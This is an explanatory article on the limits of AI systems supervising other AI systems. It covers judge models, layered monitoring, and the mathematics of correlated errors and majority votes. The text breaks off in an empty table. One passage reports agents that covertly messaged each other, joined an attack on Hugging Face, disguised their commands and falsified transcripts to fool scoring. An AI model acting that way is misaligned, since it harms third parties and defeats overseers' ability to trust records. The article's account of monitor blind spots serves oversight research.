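# Limits of AI-Only Supervision and the Role of Human Oversight

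## What does it mean for AI systems to supervise other AI systems?

One AI system supervises another when it checks the other's work. It may grade the other model's test answers, provide the feedback used to train it, monitor its actions on a computer, or investigate what happened after something went wrong. Developers give this work to models largely because modern AI systems produce far more text, code and actions than people can review. An overseer is the person or model that does the checking. In AI-only supervision, models do the checking and no person reviews the individual verdicts.

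### Language models and agents

Most of these systems are language models, which are programs that take in text and produce more text, a small piece at a time, by estimating which piece is likely to come next. A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units. Its behavior depends on the strengths of the connections between those units, called weights. Engineers train the model by repeatedly adjusting its weights so that it does better on examples, rather than by writing its rules by hand.

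*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with over 100 expert contributors, splits training into two stages. In pretraining, developers train the model on an immense quantity of text and other data, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world but has had little training in doing what users ask. Developers then adapt it in post-training, which includes showing the model good examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, each output earns a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

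For mathematics and computer code, a program can often score an answer by comparing it with a known one or by running the code. No such program exists for advice, summaries or refusals, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person judges them. Supervision by AI enters training when a model takes over that judging.

An agent is a language model with extra software that lets it run commands, edit files, search the web and send messages, then read the results and choose its next step. A user may well notice a mistake in a chatbot's reply, but an agent can make one forty steps into a job that nobody is watching.

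### Four jobs for an AI overseer

The most familiar job is grading. A judge model receives a question, an answer and usually some instructions about what counts as good, and it returns a score or picks the better of two answers. This makes it possible to test models on essays and open-ended advice, which have no answer key. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges favor models similar to themselves. A biased grade doesn't change the graded model, but it distorts people's view of the model and therefore their decision about whether to release or buy it.

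When an AI judge's verdicts are used as training feedback, they change the weights of the model being trained, so the judge's blind spots can pass into that model. Goel and colleagues also examined one form of this, weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model trains on labels written by a weaker one, in the hope that the student ends up better than its teacher.

Monitoring an agent as it works requires both speed and judgment. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes how the company monitors its internal use of its own models. The first layer consists of activation probes, small detectors that read the numbers inside a running model instead of its text. The next layers are a reviewer model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation, and finally a human response. A case that every automated layer misses will not reach a person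 by this route. OpenAI therefore also audits its internal traffic and tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

Even when investigators have days to review an incident, there may be too much material for them to read. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill found a way to exchange messages, though they should have had no contact with one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of three outside researchers, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. They had six days at OpenAI's offices to examine over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. To read every transcript, each person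 would have had to read more than seventy a day. Instead, they used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits and left much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents".

The record was also partly unreliable. Some of the agents had learned to disguise the commands they ran, and METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents did this because they wrongly believed that a model would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the test in the intended way. From the evening of July 9 until the attack began, most of the activity on their message board was about ways to trick the scoring process. An overseer of capable agents may therefore face a system that is working against it.

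### How the practice grew

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) introduced the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of getting safe behavior from a system when the true standard takes too much human time to apply often. The paper gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. Its designers want an office that would please the user after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can inspect for that long after every training run, so the designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether the user looks happy or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot that sweeps the mess under the rug does well on both. One remedy the paper suggests is to train a model to predict the result of the full evaluation, and to use its predictions in place of the human evaluator most of the time.

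A year later Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a system of this kind for video games and simulated robots. A person watched two clips of the agent's behavior, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A second network, the reward predictor, learned to assign rewards that would account for the choices people made. If the predicted rewards add up to *a* over clip A and *b* over clip B, the predictor's estimate of the chance that a person prefers A is

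P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

With totals of 2 and 1, for instance, the chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the predictor until these chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, while the agent trains to earn high predicted reward. Real people spent between half an hour and five hours on each task. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to describe with a formula.

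People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions in these experiments, and the predictor supplied the reward for the rest. So "human feedback" already meant mostly a model's prediction of how a human would judge. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used the same approach to make GPT-3, a large language model, follow written instructions.

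A reward predictor saves labor, but it has nothing to learn from if people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. People can demonstrate some tasks, and can recognize when others, like the backflip, are done well, but in harder tasks an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to spot. For these, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue for their answers in front of a human judge, each with an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. Suppose one recommends a vacation in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first points out that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point the debate has narrowed to, without surveying every fact about both places. The method depends on the paper's claim that in such a debate "it is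 harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues thought would have to be tested by experiment in any given setting.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went further in replacing people. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels identifying harmful answers. They started with a model trained on feedback about helpfulness alone, gave it prompts likely to draw out harmful answers, and had it criticize and rewrite its replies according to written principles. They then trained a model on the rewritten replies. In the next phase, that model produced pairs of answers, and a model picked the better answer in each pair according to a principle. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, which, like the 2017 reward predictor, supplied the reward for further training.

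About ten principles replaced the tens of thousands of human labels that would ordinarily have been used to train for harmlessness. People still provided the labels for helpfulness. They also compared the finished assistants, and preferred the new one to assistants trained for harmlessness with human labels. Bai and colleagues warned, however, that automating supervision might obscure how decisions get made.

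The meaning of "scalable oversight" has shifted. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires, which shifted the bottleneck from human time to human ability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) described it, without mentioning humans, as a process in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading developer using scalable oversight protocols in production, and no literature on how human oversight could keep up with large volumes of AI output.

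### Why developers turned to it

The first reason for using AI systems to supervise other AI systems was cost. Christiano and colleagues noted that reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and that having people score all of it would be prohibitively expensive. Speed also matters, both while an agent is working and during development. With AI feedback, a developer can change the standard by rewriting a principle instead of starting a new round of labeling. The volume of activity to review has also grown with the use of agents, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found.

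Another reason to use AI supervisors is that some work is difficult for people to evaluate. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, separates the high cost of frequent human evaluation from the trouble people have evaluating complex work, such as a summary of a whole book, an intricate program or a weather forecast. A company can spend more to get more hours of evaluation, but hiring more people doesn't help if they can't find the flaw in a proof. Those people will also struggle to tell whether an AI checker found it, so the case for an AI overseer is strongest where its reliability is hardest to confirm.

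### The forms of human oversight

Human oversight means that a person examines what an AI system does, or proposes to do, and can correct or stop it. In its strictest form, the person approves each action before it happens. Amodei and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that an agent may act too often or too quickly for people to check every action. Limiting approval to risky actions helps only if the agent can tell which actions are risky, and the agent also needs something safe to do while it waits. Reviewers can also become less attentive after many approvals.

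People can also review a sample. How well this works depends on how common the fault is and how the reviewers choose what to examine. If an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and a person examines 100 at random, the chance of finding even one harmful action is about one in ten. Choosing cases more selectively may help, but it doesn't always. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors and sent people the clips on which the predictors disagreed most, which made the results worse in some tasks. This method is also unlikely to send people a clip that all the predictors misjudge in the same way, because such a clip produces no disagreement.

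In the remaining form, people step in when alerted, as OpenAI's responders do at the end of their chain of monitors. This takes the least human time but depends most on the alerts being reliable. Developers can combine the forms, for example by requiring approval for a few dangerous actions, sampling the rest and keeping someone on call. Whatever the overall arrangement is called, anything outside the approvals, the sample and the alerts is supervised only by AI.

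### What the checker has to add

If a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, a checker with exactly the same knowledge and misconceptions will approve all 100 answers. The checker's verdicts are 90% accurate, but it catches none of the ten errors. Its approval carries no information about whether an answer is correct, because it approves right and wrong answers alike. A useful checker has to approve wrong answers less often than right ones, and its overall accuracy does not show whether it does.

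Irving and colleagues used Go as their model of a debate because a novice can see who won by counting the score. The players' misjudgments do not affect how the score is counted, but an AI judge may share the misjudgments of the systems it judges. Bai and colleagues set two conditions for AI supervision of powerful systems: the supervisor's ability must keep pace with that of the system it supervises, and the supervisor must stay aligned with what people intend. A supervisor could meet both conditions and still miss the system's errors if it learned in the same way. AI supervision therefore also assumes that the supervisor's judgments remain informative when the supervised system is wrong. There is a reason to test that assumption before relying on it. In Goel and colleagues' data, the mistakes of different models grew more alike as the models became more capable.

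## Why does a second checker help only if it fails differently?

Suppose two checkers review the same list of false claims, and each accepts a few by mistake. If only one accepts a claim, the disagreement gives someone a reason to look at it, but if both accept it, nobody looks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) call this false agreement in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. How often it happens depends on how often each checker errs and how much their errors overlap.

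### Two checkers

Suppose checker A accepts a share p1 of the false claims, checker B accepts a share p2, and FA is the share that both accept. If their errors are independent, B also accepts a share p2 of the false claims that A accepted, so FA is p1·p2.

To allow for errors that go together, score each mistaken acceptance as 1 and each correct rejection as 0. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both checkers err, so its average is FA. The covariance of the scores is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or FA − p1·p2. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the error correlation, ρ. A score that equals 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so rearranging gives

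FA = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1))·√(p2(1 − p2))

The term p1·p2 is the overlap expected by chance. The rest is the extra overlap that arises because the checkers tend to err on the same claims. If ρ is negative, each checker tends to be right where the other is wrong, and the overlap is smaller than expected by chance.

The error rates limit FA whatever the correlation. Two checkers cannot both accept more false claims than the more accurate one accepts alone, so FA is at most the smaller of p1 and p2. The lower limit is zero unless the two rates add up to more than 100%. For example, checkers that accept 60% and 70% of false claims must both accept at least 30% of them. Error rates that high occurred in just over half of the comparisons that Gorbett and colleagues made between models' direct yes-or-no answers, because the models said yes too readily.

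The following table assumes that A accepts 10% of false claims and B accepts 5%.

| Relation between the errors | ρ | Both accept | Share of B's errors that A exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| Moderately correlated | 0.3 | about 2.5% | about 51% |
| As correlated as possible | about 0.69 | 5% | 0% |

Out of 10,000 false claims, B accepts 500. If the errors are independent, A rejects 450 of those and accepts the other 50. With a correlation of 0.3, which is not unusual between language models, both checkers accept about 246. Each checker is as accurate as before, but A now catches only about half of B's errors. The correlation cannot reach 1 because A makes twice as many errors as B, so at least half of A's errors must be on claims that B rejects.

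If both checkers improve until each accepts only 1% of false claims, independent errors would coincide on 0.01% of those claims, or one in 10,000. At a correlation of 0.3, they coincide on about 0.31%, or 31 in 10,000. Fewer errors get through in total, but multiplying the two error rates now underestimates the risk by a factor of 31, up from five before. This is because the overlap expected by chance shrinks with the square of the error rate, while the overlap added by correlation shrinks roughly in proportion to the error rate. When two checkers have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, each catches a share (1 − ρ)(1 − p) of the other's errors. At a correlation of 0.3, that share stays below 70% however accurate the checkers become.

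A checker whose errors are less correlated with A's can still be a worse second checker if it makes more of them. Suppose a developer replaces B with a checker that accepts 20% of false claims, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.05 with A's. The new pair would jointly accept 2.6% of false claims, slightly more than A and B did. When Gorbett and colleagues measured pairs of activation probes, correlation accounted for a little under half of the false agreement, and the error rates accounted for the rest. Their models judged a fixed set of claims, and they warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another has written, which is more common in practice.

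### Majority votes

If one extra checker is not enough, one option is to add more and let them vote. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for this in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, his theorem concerns a choice between two answers. It assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is greater than one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

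Accuracy rises quickly as voters are added. If each voter is right 68% of the time, a panel of three reaches the right answer about 76% of the time, a panel of nine about 87%, and a panel of 101 more than 99.9%. The votes behave like tosses of a coin biased toward the right answer, and over many tosses the favored side almost always comes up more often.

Under the same premises, the margin of a vote says how far to trust it. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right when it leads by d votes, where each voter is right with probability p:

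1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

If nine independent voters are each right 68% of the time, a five-to-four decision is also right only 68% of the time, no better than one voter's. A unanimous decision should be wrong about once in 900 times. Real panels of models do much worse. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that when nine judge models all agreed on an item in a three-way task, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

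Independence is the premise that fails, and keeping the voters apart does not restore it. A common cause can affect all their votes without any voter influencing another. For example, jurors who never speak to each other may still all believe the same convincing liar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several such causes, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even noise or heat in the room.

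Adding judges helps less when their errors have a common cause. Suppose 80% of questions are ordinary, and each judge gets 80% of those right. The other 20% are misleading, and each judge gets only 20% of those right. Each judge is then right 68% of the time overall, and within each kind of question the judges err independently. A majority vote of nine judges raises accuracy from 80% to 98% on the ordinary questions but lowers it from 20% to 2% on the misleading ones. The panel is right 79% of the time overall, compared with 87% if the judges' errors were independent across all questions. Even an unlimited number of judges would reach only 80%, because they would get every misleading question wrong.

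Votes are independent once we hold their common causes fixed, but Condorcet's theorem then requires each voter to be right more than half the time under every set of common causes, including the misleading ones. This requirement becomes less plausible the more causes we hold fixed to make the votes independent.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result that, as a panel grows, the chance that its majority is wrong approaches the chance that shared circumstances leave each member more likely to be wrong than right. If those circumstances make some questions harder but never push members' accuracy below 50%, the majority of a large enough panel still finds the right answer, and correlation only means that the panel needs more members. So the harm comes from questions that mislead most of the panel, because adding members doesn't correct those errors.

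### What a correlated panel is worth

In 1965 the statistician Leslie Kish published a formula for survey sampling that also measures how much information a panel loses to correlation. Let each of k judges have errors with variance v, and let φ be the average correlation between pairs of judges. (For errors scored as 0 or 1, φ is the same measure as ρ.) To find the variance of the panel's average error, add up the k variances and the k(k − 1) covariances and divide by k². The result is v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The average of n independent judges would have a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

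n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

A panel of k judges is worth k votes if the judges are uncorrelated and one vote if they are perfectly correlated. At a correlation φ between those extremes, the panel is never worth more than 1/φ votes, however many judges it has. At a correlation of 0.3, nine judges are worth about 2.65 votes, a hundred are worth about 3.26, and the ceiling is 3.33. Kohli's nine judges were worth about two votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that used models to label e-commerce data, 21 judge configurations with an average correlation of 0.36 were worth about 2.6.

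Putting these effective vote counts into Condorcet's theorem can give the wrong accuracy, because the Kish formula reflects only how widely the share of correct votes varies from question to question, and accuracy also depends on other things. In the example with misleading questions, φ is about 0.26 and the nine judges are worth 2.9 votes. Three independent judges would be right 76% of the time, while these nine are right 79% of the time. A panel with a low effective number can still be useful, and the one in *SynthAVE* did better than every judge in it, but adding a tenth or twentieth similar judge makes almost no difference.

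### When every member fails at once

For oversight, the most important number is often the rate at which all the judges are wrong together, because in those cases there is no dissent to follow up. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls this rate β. Any method that chooses one of the panel's answers, whether by a vote or by routing each question to one model, fails when all the answers are wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β.

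Average pairwise correlation does not determine β. Chen proves this with two panels of three judges, here called X and Y. The table shows how many judges are wrong on each question.

| Judges wrong | Panel X | Panel Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% of questions | 0% |
| One | 0% | 75% |
| Two | 75% | 0% |
| All three | 0% | 25% |

In both panels, each judge is wrong half the time, and any two judges are both wrong on a quarter of the questions. Independent errors would produce the same rate, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet all three judges are wrong together on a quarter of the questions in Panel Y and never in Panel X. If the questions have two possible answers, a unanimous verdict is always right in Panel X and always wrong in Panel Y. A majority vote, however, is wrong on 75% of questions in Panel X and only 25% in Panel Y. Judges this inaccurate would not be useful in practice,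 but the proof extends to larger panels, and the same ambiguity arises with accurate judges.

Suppose every model fails on the same 1.5% of questions, and each also errs independently on about 3.6% of the rest. Each model is then wrong 5% of the time, and the correlation between any two is about 0.29. Two models fail together on about 1.6% of questions, and ten or a thousand models fail together on 1.5%. If the same pairwise correlation came instead from questions that varied smoothly in difficulty, with none that every model was certain to get wrong, the rate of joint failure would fall toward zero as more models were added. Someone who knew only the correlation could not tell which case applied.

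Chen tested the difference with 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model in which difficulty varies smoothly predicted 2.1% when fitted to the average pairwise correlation and 2.3% when fitted to every pair separately. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. But the gap between the observed and predicted rates also widened steadily as the pool of models grew, as expected if no model can solve some of the problems.

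A multiple-choice test can make joint failure look rarer than it would be in open-ended work, because with four options and dozens of models, at least one model is likely to guess the right letter. On a set of 130 multiple-choice science questions, the 52 models with complete results never all failed the same question. When 18 models had to answer such questions without seeing the options, all of them failed on 10 of 79, according to a panel of five judge models.

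A panel also does not have to decide by majority. If approving a dangerous action is worse than blocking a safe one, a developer can require more approvals. How well that works depends on how often the judges make the same mistake on dangerous cases, which an average over all cases can hide. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) therefore accounts for differences in error overlap between good and bad cases when setting a threshold, using votes from 28 language models on four tasks.

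### Errors that the scores cannot reveal

On two-answer questions, Panels X and Y can consist of exactly the same votes. If the answer key for Panel X is reversed, every right vote becomes wrong and every wrong vote becomes right. Questions with no errors now have three, and questions with two errors now have one, which is Panel Y's pattern of errors. Nobody could tell the panels apart from the votes alone, however many they collected.

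Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove the corresponding result for numerical scores. They write the score that judge j gives an answer as

score = q + b_j + e_j

Here q is the answer's true quality, b_j is the judge's general leniency or harshness on that prompt, and e_j is its error on this particular answer. Now pick any quantity h that varies from answer to answer and averages zero. Add it to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

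score = (q + h) + b_j + (e_j − h)

The two h's cancel, so every score stays the same, as does anything calculated from the scores, including their average and spread. But the answer's true quality and the judges' shared error are both different. If three judges give an essay 8, 8 and 9, those scores fit equally well whether the essay deserves an 8 and one judge was a little generous, or it deserves a 5 and all three overrate its confident style.

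Disagreement among judges measures only the errors they do not share. Suppose each judge's error is a common part c plus an individual part u, and that these parts are independent. The average error of J judges has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J, so adding judges reduces only the individual part. The expected disagreement among them is Var(u)·(J − 1)/J, which does not depend on c. A panel can therefore be unanimous and badly wrong. Selection makes this worse because a system that generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest average score favors answers that benefit from the common error.

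Using a stronger model as a reference doesn't solve the problem. If the stronger model shares the error, the comparison will hide it. Afrin and Shihab show that if it makes unrelated errors, these look just like an error shared by all the judges on the panel. They suggest using two references that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge model. The correction works only if the two references' errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's.

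Logic can sometimes supply the outside information. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one had to be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." If two models accept both claims, they share an error that can be detected without an answer key. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of those, they also accept the true claim, and the contradiction exposes the shared error. In the other four, they reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and look correct. A model trained to be consistent would make nearly all its errors in this form, so the check works least well on the models that seem most coherent.

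Agreement is still some evidence that judges are right, because judges who know the answer will agree. The strength of that evidence depends on how often they agree for other reasons, which only a comparison with something outside the panel can show. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models diagnose students' difficulties from 100 passages of mathematics tutoring. On kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the consensus of human readers. Without the human readings, the models' agreement would have made their diagnoses seem reliable.

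The same applies when one model answers a question repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 attempts at each question in a run. Greater agreement among the attempts went with greater accuracy in every condition, but only weakly. On graduate-level science questions, when at least 80% of the largest model's attempts gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. The 48% figure does not carry over to current models, which get far more of these questions right. But the largest model was the most consistent of those tested, and it was no more accurate than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

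## How often do models from different makers make the same mistakes?

Researchers have measured how often models fail on the same questions and how often they then choose the same wrong answer. Both measures are needed because two models can both be wrong on a question with ten options and still disagree, which would alert anyone who compared their answers. On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong have given the same answer, so comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake.

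### The same wrong answer

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), reused models' answers from two public leaderboards, which rank models by test score. The Hugging Face leaderboard had the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's leaderboard, Helm, had those of 71 models to 14,042. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option.

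When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, they would have matched about 13% of the time on Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, and 33% on Helm, where all have four. Every pair on Hugging Face matched more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm. Some matches had an obvious explanation, such as two closely related Llama models from Meta that matched 97% of the time. But Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same answer to 99.87% of those, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

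These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong. The average pair gave the same wrong answer to 17.7% of all questions on Hugging Face and 9.2% on Helm, according to figures that Gorbett and colleagues cite from this work.

The gap between 13% and 42% doesn't measure how much AI models in particular resemble one another, because random choice is a low baseline. Exam writers pick wrong options that will tempt people who half know the subject, so two students would probably also match more often than chance. The leaderboards include no student results to compare. For an overseer, though, it makes little difference why two models chose the same wrong option.

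Some of the matches may not be errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) had earlier compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, the test behind the Hugging Face figures. Even the least similar pair matched on wrong answers about three standard deviations more often than chance. All 37 models failed 160 of the questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models agreed on one "wrong" answer, but in six of those seven the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Bradley considered such questions exceptional.

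Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, across 1,800 pairings, and rated 450 of the pairings by hand. They subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences between models. The correlation was about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. Noise in the human ratings can inflate this figure, because the same human rating is subtracted from both models' ratings. Even if two models' errors were independent, the correlation would be 0.5 if the human ratings were as noisy as the models'.

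Similar ratings from different models can shut the same applicants out of many jobs. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants in its ranking. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, but an applicant whom one model underrated was unlikely to do better at the next firm.

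### Are better models more alike?

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair adds to the match rate when the other features stay fixed. The first row below is for two models of average accuracy from different companies and, where known, with different base architectures. The last row combines the effects of each model's accuracy with the extra effect of both being accurate.

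| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average unrelated pair | 39.8% | 60.2% | 0.65 |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | +0.02 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | not available | not available |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points | +0.09 |

On Hugging Face, accuracy and having the same maker had effects of similar size. On Helm, accuracy had about six times the effect of having the same maker. The Helm estimates imply that two highly accurate models from different companies would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both missed, compared with 62% for two average models from one company. For the résumés, the effect of having the same maker was within the margin of error.

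Accurate models also agree more simply because they are more often both right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy will both be right on 81% of questions, while two with 50% accuracy will both be right on only 25%. Goel and colleagues devised a measure of similarity, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), that removes this effect. CAPA first computes the observed agreement, which is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products, then averages these sums over all questions.

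Next comes the agreement to expect from unrelated models. Let a1 and a2 be the average probability that each model gives to the correct option, and suppose that each spreads the rest evenly over the wrong ones. On questions with m options,

expected = a1·a2 + (1 − a1)(1 − a2)/(m − 1)

If the number of options varies, the average of 1/(m − 1) takes the place of the last factor. Then

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

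A CAPA of zero means the models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and a negative value means they agree less often. Suppose two models each assign the correct option an average probability of 80% on four-option questions. Their expected agreement is about 65%. If their observed agreement is 75%, CAPA is about 0.28, meaning their agreement is about 28% of the way from expected agreement to complete agreement.

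Unlike a plain error correlation, CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and takes confidence into account. For example, if one model gives the first of two options 51% and another gives it 49%, their top answers differ, but their probabilities are almost identical. CAPA does not correct for some wrong options being more tempting than others, because its baseline assumes that unrelated models are equally likely to choose any wrong option.

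Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, using MMLU-Pro and a second collection of hard questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy. Within each group, they compared only models from different developers, so that a company's copies and variants of one model could not produce the result. Similarity rose with accuracy, both overall and within individual subjects. Kim and colleagues' Hugging Face data overlap with Goel and colleagues' data, but their Helm data show the same trend in a different set of models.

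Faulty answer keys alone could produce such a trend. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 2% of a test's questions. Those questions account for about one in 25 apparent errors by a model that scores 50%, but about two in five by a model that scores 95%. Another accurate model will be marked wrong for the same answer on most of them. The models in Goel and colleagues' study were mostly too far from a perfect score for this to explain much. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, got 51% on the MMLU-Pro questions used in one experiment. But as models get better at a test, the errors they still share on it become weaker evidence of shared misconceptions.

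### What nine judges add up to

A panel of models is supposed to be more reliable than a single model because its members differ. Kohli's panel had nine judges from seven developers, but together they were worth about two independent votes. The judges were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main task, each judge read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each of the 1,000 pairs, and their most common label served as the correct answer.

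The errors of any two judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel of nine worth 2.18 effective votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Five judges were worth 1.96, so the last four added less than a quarter of a vote. The other tasks gave similar figures. The table also shows Kohli's simulation of how a panel with the same error patterns would score if its members voted independently, allowing for differences in question difficulty.

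| Task | Effective votes | Panel majority | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| A second set of sentence pairs | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best judge matched the panel on the first task and beat it on the others. However, Kohli could identify the best judge only by scoring all nine against the correct answers, and the best judge changed from Qwen3-32B on the first task to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. The average judge was right 67.5% of the time on the first task, so the panel still protected against choosing a poor judge.

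Kohli also reports that panels of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the first three tasks, about twice as many as the models. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten of the hundred labels on file for each item and treating the people who wrote them as interchangeable. The answer key also favored people, because the correct answer was whichever label those same people had chosen most often. Their most common answer always counted as right, even if it was a misreading, while all nine models could be wrong about an item together. The figures therefore don't establish that people's mistakes are more independent than models'.

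The same key may exaggerate the models' shared errors. All nine judges were marked wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, but on average 35% of people had given the panel's answer to those pairs, so some were open to interpretation. Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared errors, though. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes, and the chatbot task, which had a fixed answer key, produced the lowest figure of the four tasks.

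More complex ways of combining the judges' votes gained little over a simple majority. The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes, without an answer key. It did slightly worse than a simple majority on the first task. Its best result was a gain of 0.8 points on the explanation task, about a tenth of the gap to the simulated independent panel. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires an answer key, never added more than 0.2 points. Weights that also accounted for correlations between judges gained 1.4 points on the chatbot task but lost 2.5 points on the explanation task.

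Another option is to change how many approvals a decision needs. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* tests this with 174,384 votes by 28 models, which had to approve or reject factual claims, worked solutions to math problems, short programs and answers to trick questions. The researchers set the thresholds using half of the questions and tested them on the other half. Setting each threshold according to how bad wrong approvals were relative to wrong rejections reduced losses by 13% compared with a simple majority. Allowing for correlated errors as well raised the reduction to 16%. Most of the benefit came from deciding which mistake was worse, which a developer can do without measuring correlations. Increasing the committee from three models to 25 cut losses by between 11% and 21% on three of the tasks but slightly increased them on the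 math solutions.

Instead of having models vote, a developer could send each question to the model most likely to get it right. Chen built four routers to do this with a pool of 15 models. The best router achieved 9% of the possible gain over always using the strongest model, a result within the margin of error. One router, the language model GPT-5 mini, received a description of each model's strengths and sent every question to the same top model.

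### Does a checker from another company help?

Choosing a checker from a different model family is a common precaution. The table compares the average error correlation within and across families for Kohli's nine judges, the 15 models in Chen's routing experiments, and 15 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) that Gorbett and colleagues tested with two kinds of activation probe.

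| Models and task | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
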